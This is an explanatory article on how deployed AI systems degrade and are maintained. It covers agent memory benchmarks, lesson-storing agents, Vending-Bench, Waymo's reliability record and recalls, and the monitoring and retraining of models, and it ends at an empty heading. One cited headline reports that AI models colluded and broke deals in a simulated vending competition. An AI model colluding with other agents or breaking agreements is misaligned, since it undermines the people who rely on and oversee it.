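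In revision failures, the agent gives an outdated value. One user's coworking space went through 40 versions over 200 sessions, from QuirkHub to ZenCubicle and eventually to OrbitHaven. Questions about the history of such changes are harder still. With the whole history in its input, GPT-6 Luna (one of the newer models tested) named the current value 94% of the time with six versions and 83% with thirty, while its accuracy in counting the versions fell from 92% to 6%.

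Maintenance losses occur when developers replace the model that writes the memory. The researchers did this at session 30 and compared the run with a paired one that kept the old model. Suppose a memory holds eight facts at session 8, and six survive to session 50 with the old model but only one survives after the replacement. The loss due to the replacement is then five of the eight facts, or 63%. The measured loss was 64% when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in writing a consolidating summary. The newer model was much worse at preserving facts in this kind of summary, but it confused similar facts less often with nearly every memory system, so a hospital that installed the upgrade would have had no reason to expect the loss.

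### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer does not reveal which part of the memory to repair. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeat each question under three conditions. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, a perfect search supplies every relevant item from the agent's own memory, including the misleading ones. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversation. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under these conditions, then

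retrieval error = A₂ − A₁,
writing error = A₃ − A₂,
use error = 1 − A₃.

If the accuracies are 60%, 85% and 98%, for example, searching accounts for 25 points of the loss, what the harness stored accounts for 13, and the model's use of good evidence accounts for 2.

When asked about the budget app, six of the seven systems in this part of the study wrongly answered StarlingBank. Perfect search corrected three of them, including Naive RAG, but the other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation. Mem0, for instance, had stored both apps and both banks, but no stored item connected ZephyrBank to PennyTrack.

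When agents read only the original passages, use errors at session 50 were 3% or less in the six systems for which the paper reports them. When the researchers mixed the same passages into what the agent had been reading, the error rate stayed at 2% for Naive RAG but rose to 20% for Mem0. A poor note can therefore cause errors even when the correct information is next to it.

### The size of the losses

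The table compares the older GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna. Each cell gives GPT-4o mini's result first, in per cent or percentage points. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50, and interference is the fall in accuracy on facts still in memory. Revision is the share of changing details for which the agent gave a version other than the current one. Maintenance is the extra share of stored facts lost after the other model took over, so a negative number means fewer were lost.

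| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0, 0 | 37, 37 | 57, 54 | not applicable |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0, 0 | 30, 27 | 70, 59 | 0, 0 |
| Notebook | 76, 9 | 17, 3 | 50, 6 | −21, 18 |
| Summary | 88, 56 | 15, 21 | 56, 13 | −3, 24 |
| Consolidating summary | 88, 97 | 16, 17 | 19, 4 | 7, −1 |
| A-Mem | 0, 0 | 48, 36 | 72, 74 | 0, 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0, 0 | 35, 22 | 87, 85 | 0, 0 |
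| LightMem | 22, 1 | 31, 23 | 65, 52 | 0, 0 |
| SimpleMem | 8, 0 | 29, 11 | 43, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Mem0 | 10, 8 | 29, 18 | 87, 35 | −1, 1 |

A stronger model fixes problems only in the stages it carries out itself. The model writes and edits the notebook, and with the newer model the notebook's accuracy on facts at session 50 rose from 19% to 87%. With Naive RAG, where a separate search tool chooses the passages, accuracy rose only from 58% to 62%. The consolidating summary was poor with both models, and its word limit is a likely reason. The notebook had no such limit, so some of its advantage may come from having more space.

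GPT-6 Luna did best without a memory system, scoring 94% with the whole history in its input, while GPT-4o mini scored 8%. But the fifty sessions came to only about 122,000 tokens. An assistant in daily use would eventually produce more text than fits in its input, or more than its owner wants to pay to process.

The losses do not measure how fast real assistants decay, because the conversations are synthetic and the researchers packed the competing facts of 200 sessions into 50. Results also varied widely between simulated users. For example, GPT-6 Luna's summary had a maintenance loss of 24 points with a standard deviation of 50 over 18 histories, so the loss is only about two standard errors from zero. The order of magnitude of the largest losses is informative, but small differences between systems are not.

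The agents would probably do worse in real use than they do on direct questions. When the researchers asked for an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of asking for the nutritionist's name, accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

### Agents that learn from their mistakes

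AgingBench tests whether agents remember facts. Experiments on whether agents get better at tasks by storing lessons have had more favourable results. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method in which the same language model attempts a task, reviews the attempt and writes short lessons for a playbook. Ordinary code adds them to the playbook and removes duplicates. Each lesson is stored with counts of how often it helped and how often it misled.

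ACE adds separate entries because rewriting a whole memory is risky. In one run of an earlier method, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. One AgingBench notebook failed in the same way when GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five.

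ACE was tested on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated email, files and other applications. The average score was 42.4% without memory and 51.9% with the earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE reached 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook and 59.5% with one built from training tasks. In both cases, it had no correct answers to learn from, only signals such as whether the agent's code ran.

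That feedback determined whether ACE helped or hurt on a test of labelling terms in financial documents. The model scored 70.7% without memory, 76.7% with ACE when it received the correct answer after each attempt, and 67.3% with ACE when it did not. On a second finance test, which required calculations, ACE raised the score by 11 points even without the correct answers. Stored lessons can therefore help without feedback, but a developer would need some correct answers to check whether they do.

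Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, let a language model judge each attempt at a task and extract lessons from both successes and failures. Before a new task, the harness looks up the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks. On 684 tasks on simulated websites, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, but raising its accuracy to 90% in simulations made little difference, so the method tolerates a fair amount of bad feedback.

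Lessons from failures seem to have contributed to the gain. On the shopping site, the agent completed 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The last increase is about six tasks out of 187, so a repeat might give a different result. Storing failures also gives the agent more examples, so the comparison does not show that a failure is more useful than another success would be.

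New lessons can also break behaviour that used to work. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this "harness-level forgetting". To prevent it, they accept a change to the harness only if it improves results on the current task and does not cause too many failures on a set of old cases. They tested this with a frozen 9-billion-parameter model on six kinds of household task in a text-based simulation. With an unchanged harness, the success rate was 47.1%. With no new failures allowed on the old cases, the rate reached 61.7%, and earlier skills declined by an average of 2.6 points from their best level. With no limit on such failures, the rate reached 63.0%, but the average decline was 10.9 points.

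The test on old cases therefore prevented most of the forgetting with little downside. The method's advantage over other methods is less clear. The paper's text gives 55.6% as the best result among them, but its table shows 60.7% for MemRL, with less forgetting than either version of the new method. The test also needs old cases with known criteria for success.

### A simulated year in business

These experiments consist of separate tasks, whereas in Vending-Bench 2, developed by Andon Labs, an agent runs one simulated vending-machine business for a year without help. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, prices and refunds while some suppliers cheat and some deliveries arrive late or never. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes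 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the harness keeps only 69,000 tokens in the model's input, so the agent must rely on notes and reminders for anything older.

TechFeed reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average of $11,182. Keeping a business profitable for a simulated year is a considerable achievement, but the model made only about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make.

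An owner would also want to know the worst result. Four runs that end with $13,977 and one that ends with almost nothing have the same average as five steady runs of $11,182. In the original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. Every model they tested had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule. Those models are now old, but an average can still hide a bad run.

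Results also depend on the other agents in the environment. TechFeed describes a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email and trade with one another. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the $11,182 as the result of this contest, but it comes from the runs without competitors.) A newer model may not do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) rates Opus 4.8 "much worse" on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

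An agent's final balance cannot show whether it learned from its troubles. An agent that got better at handling dishonest suppliers could end the year with the same balance as one that did well in spring and then lost track of its orders.

### Similar tasks or new disturbances?

Stored experience helps most when it comes from related work. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) mixed 398 tasks of seven kinds, including database queries, poker hands and conversations with bank customers. It compared agents that kept nothing between tasks, agents that kept one history for all tasks, and agents whose harness grouped earlier tasks and supplied only the matching group's history. In a fourth version, the harness also chose a type of memory for each group. The table gives average rewards over five runs, where the maximum reward is 1.

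| Model | No history | One shared history | Grouped histories | Groups with a choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

A shared history helped little, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no history. Grouping the same experience by similarity substantially improved every model's results. Gemini 3.7 Flash was less consistent with the most elaborate version, with rewards between 0.111 and 0.272, compared with 0.199 to 0.245 for grouped histories.

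ReasoningBank provides some evidence that the benefits of memory transfer more widely. On a web-browsing test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, memory raised the share of correct steps by 4.6 percentage points on new tasks, 2.2 points on new websites and 4.7 points in new subject areas. But the memory started empty and grew during the test, so the gain in a new subject area may partly come from earlier tasks in that same area. The agent also rarely finished a whole task in new subject areas, succeeding on 1.6% of them with memory and 1.0% without it. On the 29 tasks in the main experiment that spanned several websites, the three models together succeeded in 9 of 87 attempts with memory and 5 of 87 without it.

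None of these studies runs the exposure test, which here would compare an agent with notes from a disturbed week to one with notes from the same number of tasks in an ordinary week. ReasoningBank compares agents with and without memory, so its gains could come from any experience, including experience under ordinary conditions.

AgingBench comes closest to varying disorder alone, because some of its 200-session histories differ mainly in how often the user's details change. With Naive RAG, accuracy on the current value of a changing detail fell from 97% with six versions to 32% with thirty. Accuracy on details that never changed stayed between 96% and 100% in all of these histories.

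## Do systems repaired after failures fail less often?

Agents with memory can change without help, but most systems in service improve because people find a failure, correct it and release a new version. Supporters of this process claim that the model and its maintainers together gain from each failure. If so, failures should become rarer as corrections accumulate. Driverless cars are a good test case because their makers update the software often and have to report crashes to the US government. Some makers also publish how many miles their cars drive, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile.

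### Counting failures as use accumulates

Engineers have a standard way to describe whether a machine improves as its makers repair it. In the power-law model of reliability growth, the number of failures expected after t units of use is

N(t) = λt^β.

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a system fails 10 times in its first 100 units of use and about 4 times in the next 100. With β = 1.2 instead, it fails about 251 times in the first 100 units and about 326 times in the next 100.

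A β below 1 shows that recorded failures became rarer, but not that earlier failures were the reason. The makers may have bought better sensors, or the system may have moved to easier work. β also falls if staff stop reporting minor faults, even though the system is no better.

### Four companies on California's roads

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat every software update as a repair and ask whether failures then become rarer. They analyse 479 disengagements (occasions when a car left autonomous mode) from tests on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they estimate a steady monthly change in disengagements per mile, and they widen the margins of error where the monthly counts varied more than chance would explain. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals based on those margins.

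| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise's disengagement rate fell by more than half in a year, and Pony AI's fell even faster. Waymo's showed no clear trend but was the lowest, at about one disengagement per 12,000 miles. A company that has already corrected its common faults has less room to improve, so the lack of a trend doesn't necessarily indicate poor maintenance. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) had earlier fitted several growth curves to records from the same four companies and, according to Pan and colleagues, also found that only some had improved.

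Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure. A test driver who comes to trust the car will take over less often, and a company can lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier routes. Pan and colleagues also point out that the count excludes dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now runs cars with nobody at the wheel, so crashes are a better measure. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human-driver benchmarks built from police reports and official mileage estimates. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

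Waymo has since used similar methods to publish results for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

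An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that self-driving cars crash less than human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The reduction in crashes of all kinds was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, though differences in which crashes must be reported to the police may explain some of that gap.

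Each of these figures pools all the miles in its period, so it shows an average rather than a trend. Waymo says that dividing the miles by software version would leave too few crashes in each group for a precise comparison. Comparing its totals from different dates gives a rough check for a trend, but the result depends on the kind of crash.

The rate of crashes with any reported injury seems to have risen. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023, compared with 0.67 by June 2026. But the earlier rate is based on only three crashes, and the human benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, as Waymo's locations and methods changed. The summary by Kusano and colleagues puts the early reduction relative to the benchmark at 85%, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80% for the same mileage. Both are close to the current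 82%.

Crashes in which an airbag opened are more informative. Waymo mentions 34 of them in 71.1 million miles in an explanation of statistical significance. The current rate implies about 79 in 271.3 million miles, so about 45 happened in the later 200 million. The rate therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.22 per million miles, while the human benchmark hardly changed. A growth curve through these two totals has a β of about 0.63. If the rate had been constant, about 21 of the 79 crashes would have happened in the first 71.1 million miles, and chance is unlikely to explain as many as 34.

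This is probably a real improvement, but Waymo sometimes revises its methods, and the early count may include crashes it would now exclude. The mix of cities also changed. Even if β were exactly 0.63, we could not conclude that Waymo had learned from its crashes, because it also introduced a sixth generation of its driving system during this period.

Further improvement may be slower. About half the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's rate is only 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% below it at intersections. The Insurance Institute found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of these collisions another driver probably hit the Waymo. Repairs to Waymo's software can prevent only some of these collisions.

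### The San Francisco power cut

Crash rates also omit failures that don't involve a crash. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights on major roads and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile networks as well. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the basic rule worked. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

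A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 8. If requests double to 16, delays barely increase. If they rise to 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes more. Tests at twice the normal request rate would not have revealed this problem.

Police had to direct traffic, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to depots in waves. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

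Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Whether the system failed therefore depends on what it includes. The software handled most of the dark signals, but the cars, remote staff and managers together did not cope with the city as a whole. IoT Insider reports that Waymo acknowledged designing some of its procedures during early deployment. A confirmation check that is sensible for a few dozen cars can become a bottleneck when the fleet grows, even if nothing else changes.

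Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts. The update should help in the next power cut. It is much less clear that it would help after an earthquake, when roads might be damaged and the cars might have no connection to the remote staff. The exposure test is about new disturbances of that kind.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them. This case is better documented than the power cut because school buses carry cameras and the company had to file a formal account with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

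That account, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to an earlier improvement. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The feature existed before the release but caused this behaviour only afterwards, a kind of fault engineers call a regression.

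Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, a safety committee approved a correction on 30 October, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction reached the last car eight weeks after the first known case, which is fast for the car industry. In December Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo told KSAT that its cars were now better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

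Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November, an average of 1.5 a week (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*). Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*), though some of those cars may not have had the correction yet. By mid-January the count was 24 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

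That is five more violations in perhaps six school weeks, allowing for holidays, compared with the nine expected at the old rate. Even if nothing had changed, five or fewer would occur about 12% of the time. The correction may well have helped, but these numbers are too small to establish that, and it clearly did not end the problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, examined a violation on 12 January 2026 that involved a different failure. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so human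 drivers are not a demanding standard here.

The November correction changed the car's software, but in January a person gave the wrong answer. There were probably other causes too, since Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, three months before the faulty release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Counting only how often cars pass school buses makes this look like one problem that repairs failed to fix, when there may have been several faults with the same result.

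In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Most of the incidents happened after the correction, which alone reveals little about their rate because nearly a year had passed since then. But if Waymo is right about the citations, and citations are a fair guide to incidents, most of the later incidents must have happened between mid-November and March. The weekly number then cannot have fallen far at first, although fleet growth would account for some of the incidents. The drop after March would suggest that later changes worked better than the first correction.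 Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion on either point.

### Why repairs may not accumulate

Jin and Lee objected to repairing faults one by one because new ones may appear faster than people can correct them. Expansion is an obvious source of new faults. After Waymo's cars began using freeways, the company had to recall its software again because the cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, and the cars returned to freeways in late June 2026. In the Insurance Institute's study, Austin was the only city where Waymo crashed slightly more often than human drivers. TechSpot attributes this to low mileage, since Waymo was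 still testing there. Whatever the reason, a safety record from familiar cities is weak evidence of how the cars will perform in a new one.

Repairs can also cause faults, as the August release did when it changed the cars' predictions. Tests on old cases catch only failures already seen, and the new behaviour around school buses may not have been among them. Rare faults are also hard to catch by sampling. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement by Waymo's safety chief that its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. At that rate, a fault this rare soon shows up in use.

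Maintainers have much less to learn from when conditions are rarer. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The recall report filed with NHTSA covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years and well over 100 million miles before the company acted. City-wide power cuts are rarer still. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of them would stop the fleet, Waymo would need to get through 29 in a row without the fleet stopping. No company will collect that evidence on the road, so companies have to rely on simulations, which include only the conditions their designers thought of.

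Maintainers cannot repair a failure they never hear about. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, the agency judged the likelihood of earlier cases to be "high". Cameras on the buses then gave Austin a count of cases that did not depend on the company. Most mistakes by driverless cars are not independently recorded, and such records are even rarer in most other uses of machine learning. If the hospital's risk score misses a patient whom a nurse checks anyway, the miss may go unrecorded.

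Repair depends on the organisation as well as the model. The organisation has to notice the failure, work out its cause, correct it, and keep the lesson in a form that survives changes of staff and software. Pan and colleagues recommend a formal system, borrowed from older branches of engineering, for reporting failures, analysing them and checking each correction. Waymo's recall report describes most of these steps, and they worked for the fault the company had identified. But what Waymo learned about its prediction software could not prevent a remote worker's mistake, which had to be addressed through staff training and procedures.

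### How to tell learning from ordinary progress

Waymo's airbag record suggests that its system improved, while the school-bus case shows a repair that was at best incomplete. Neither shows how much the company's failures contributed to its progress. Measuring that would require miles and failures for each software version, along with a record of which failure prompted which change. According to TechSpot, companies must report crashes but don't have to disclose their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage and can include every company that files reports. However, this comparison cannot show whether crashes became rarer overall.

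With better records, researchers could compare three groups of errors before and after a repair. Suppose that after a correction for school buses, illegal passes fall by 80%, errors around stopped ambulances fall by 30%, and unrelated parking errors fall by 10%. The fall in parking errors estimates ordinary progress. The extra 20-point fall in ambulance errors would suggest that the repair also prevented failures nobody had reported yet, which repairs must do if maintenance is to get ahead of new faults.

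When a correction is released gradually, cars that have it can also be compared with cars that don't. Between 5 and 17 November, some of Waymo's cars had the correction and others did not. If the company had published how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed, outsiders could have measured the correction's effect on the same streets in the same weeks. They would still need to count other kinds of error to find out whether the correction made the cars better or worse in other ways.

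Developers could run the exposure test in simulation. They would train one version of the model on data that include a year's failures and another on the same amount of uneventful driving, then test both on new failures from the following year. This would measure only what the model learned, not what engineers and remote staff learned.

Even the simple growth curve cannot be estimated for language-model agents. Pan and colleagues find no public collection of field records that links agents' failures to the amount of use, the software version and the corrections made. Lists of incidents exist, but they don't measure use, so a list that grows every year could mean that agents are failing more often or just that more people are using them.

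## What upkeep requires, what it costs and who does it

Waymo took eight weeks to get its school-bus correction onto every car, and the cycle of correction repeats for as long as a model is in use. To maintain the hospital's risk score in the same way, somebody has to notice that the score is performing worse, find the cause, obtain recent cases with known outcomes, retrain the model, test the new version, release it, and be ready to go back to the old one.

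Engineers should find the cause before retraining the model because different causes need different remedies. Suppose the score starts to miss sick patients. If laboratory results now arrive two hours later, engineers should repair the data feed, since retraining would only teach the model to predict without those results. If doctors have begun to treat high lactate differently, engineers should retrain the model on records from after the change. If a bad influenza winter has doubled the share of patients who deteriorate, correcting the predicted percentages with Bayes' rule may be enough.

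The new version then has to pass tests on recent patients and on older cases that the current version gets right, because retraining can break what used to work. A careful hospital would also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing its scores to nurses. To be able to return to the old version, the hospital has to keep its weights, the matching alert threshold and the code that prepares the inputs. Even then, the old model will misread laboratory results if the laboratory has changed its units in the meantime.

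### Early alarms and late outcomes

A hospital can monitor the score's inputs on the day they arrive, without waiting to learn what happened to the patients. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For an input such as pulse, it compares the share of patients at or below each value in the old and new records, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. With n records in each set, the test reports a change, at the usual 5% error rate, if the gap exceeds about

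1.36 × √(2/n).

With 100 records in each set, the gap has to exceed 19 percentage points before the test reports a change. With a million, 0.2 points is enough, so a large organisation will detect changes far too small to affect its model. Testing many inputs adds more false alarms. If a score has 20 unrelated inputs and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one test reports a change.

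Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, measured how bad this problem is for models that predict failures of computing jobs at Google and of hard disks at Backblaze, a storage company. They called a period harmful if the model's error rate rose significantly from the period before. They compared the standard test on all inputs with their method, McUDI, which tests only the inputs that matter most to the model.

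| Method | Disks: harmful periods flagged | Disks: harmless periods flagged | Jobs: harmful periods flagged | Jobs: harmless periods flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 72% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| McUDI | 69% | 56% | 82% | 99% |

The standard test flagged harmless periods more often than harmful ones, so its alarms were useless for deciding when to retrain. McUDI's alarms were somewhat informative for disks but not for jobs. Retraining only when McUDI raised an alarm reduced the number of records that experts had to label by 6% for disks and 9% for jobs, with almost no loss of accuracy. For disks, the model had an AUROC of 0.90 without retraining and 0.91 with retraining every period, so the roughly four million labels used for retraining may not have been worth their cost.

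Comparing predictions with outcomes is a more direct check. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) recommend testing whether the predicted share of each outcome matches the observed share. They warn that a model could pass this test by predicting the average risk for everyone, but they found the test surprisingly useful for detecting sudden changes in the world.

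The drawback is that a change can take months to detect. Suppose the hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and the score predicts that 5% will deteriorate, but the true share has risen to 6%. After a month, the hospital expects 42 cases and sees about 50. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, because the standard deviation is 6. After four months, it expects 167 cases and sees about 200, with a standard deviation of 13. It can then be fairly confident that something has changed. If the outcome is a diagnosis that takes weeks to confirm, as in one of the systems Kopanitsa studied, those weeks add to the delay.

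The hospital can combine the two methods by having doctors review a sample of recent cases whenever the inputs change. If the score is normally right for 85% of patients, a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A sample that size would reveal a fall to 75% within days, but not a fall to 83%.

### Hidden technical debt

Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine-learning systems are fast and cheap to build but expensive to maintain, because they have all the problems of ordinary software and others that come from depending on data. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992 as a metaphor for the long-term costs of developing software quickly.

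Programmers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing software into parts with clear boundaries. This doesn't work well inside a trained model, because the best weight for each input depends on the other inputs. Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. Even making an input more accurate can make the model's predictions worse. Suppose the hospital's analysers have always read lactate 10% too low, and the model learned its weights from those readings. When a technician recalibrates the analysers, every reading rises by about 11%, and the score starts to overstate risk.

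Other people may also depend on a model without telling its developers. A bed manager might copy risk scores into a spreadsheet that forecasts demand. When the developers correct scores that were too high, they also lower the forecast, without knowing that the spreadsheet exists. Old code is another danger. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of unexpected behaviour from obsolete experimental code.

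"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that machine-learning code may make up at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out of the model. Retraining may therefore be a small part of the work. The paper draws on its authors' experience and gives no figures for staff time. It also concedes that technical debt has no strict measure, and that a team may be accumulating it even while working quickly.

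### How many organisations monitor their models

Later surveys suggest that much of this work does not happen. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), practitioners estimated that their organisations monitored fewer than 40% of their production models at all. About a third of respondents put the share below 20%, and about a fifth put it at 80% or more. About 71% said their organisation had no established practices for running models in service, such as automated pipelines for retraining and release. Common complaints were having to build their own monitoring tools and not knowing which metrics to choose.

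*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 people, found that practitioners often struggled with declining performance, slow responses, limited resources and security violations once their models were in use. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and South America, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

Low spending on upkeep can therefore mean either that a model needs little maintenance because its task is stable, such as marking names in news articles, or that nobody has checked whether it still works.

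### How often to retrain

A simple formula shows how the cost of retraining affects the best schedule. Let C be the full cost of one retraining, including labels, tests and release. Suppose a freshly trained model causes no loss, and the monthly loss from its being out of date then grows by k each month. After t months the loss is kt per month, so over an interval of T months it adds up to kT²/2. Adding C and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

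C/T + kT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The slope with respect to T is −C/T² + k/2, which is zero at

T = √(2C/k),

where the average monthly cost is √(2Ck). If C is $20,000 and k is $1,000, the hospital should retrain about every 6.3 months, at an average cost of about $6,300 a month. If C is only $500, it should retrain every month, at a cost of $1,000.

The interval doesn't need to be exact, because retraining twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the average cost by only 25%. Since T depends on the square root of C/k, the hospital could misjudge k by up to a factor of four and still pay at most 25% above the minimum. Larger errors can be expensive. With C at $20,000, monthly retraining would cost $20,500 a month, more than three times the minimum.

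Under the same formula, automation that reduced C from $20,000 to $500 would save about $5,300 a month. An automated pipeline that cost $100,000 to build would then pay for itself in 19 months, if it needed no upkeep of its own.

*The Cost of Missed States* (2026) derives the same trade-off for a system that uses resources to refresh its record of a steadily changing quantity. With a fixed number of refreshes, the best schedule spaces them as evenly as possible. For example, replacing gaps of two and six months with two gaps of four months reduces the total of kT²/2 over the gaps from 20k to 16k.

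### Where the formula fails

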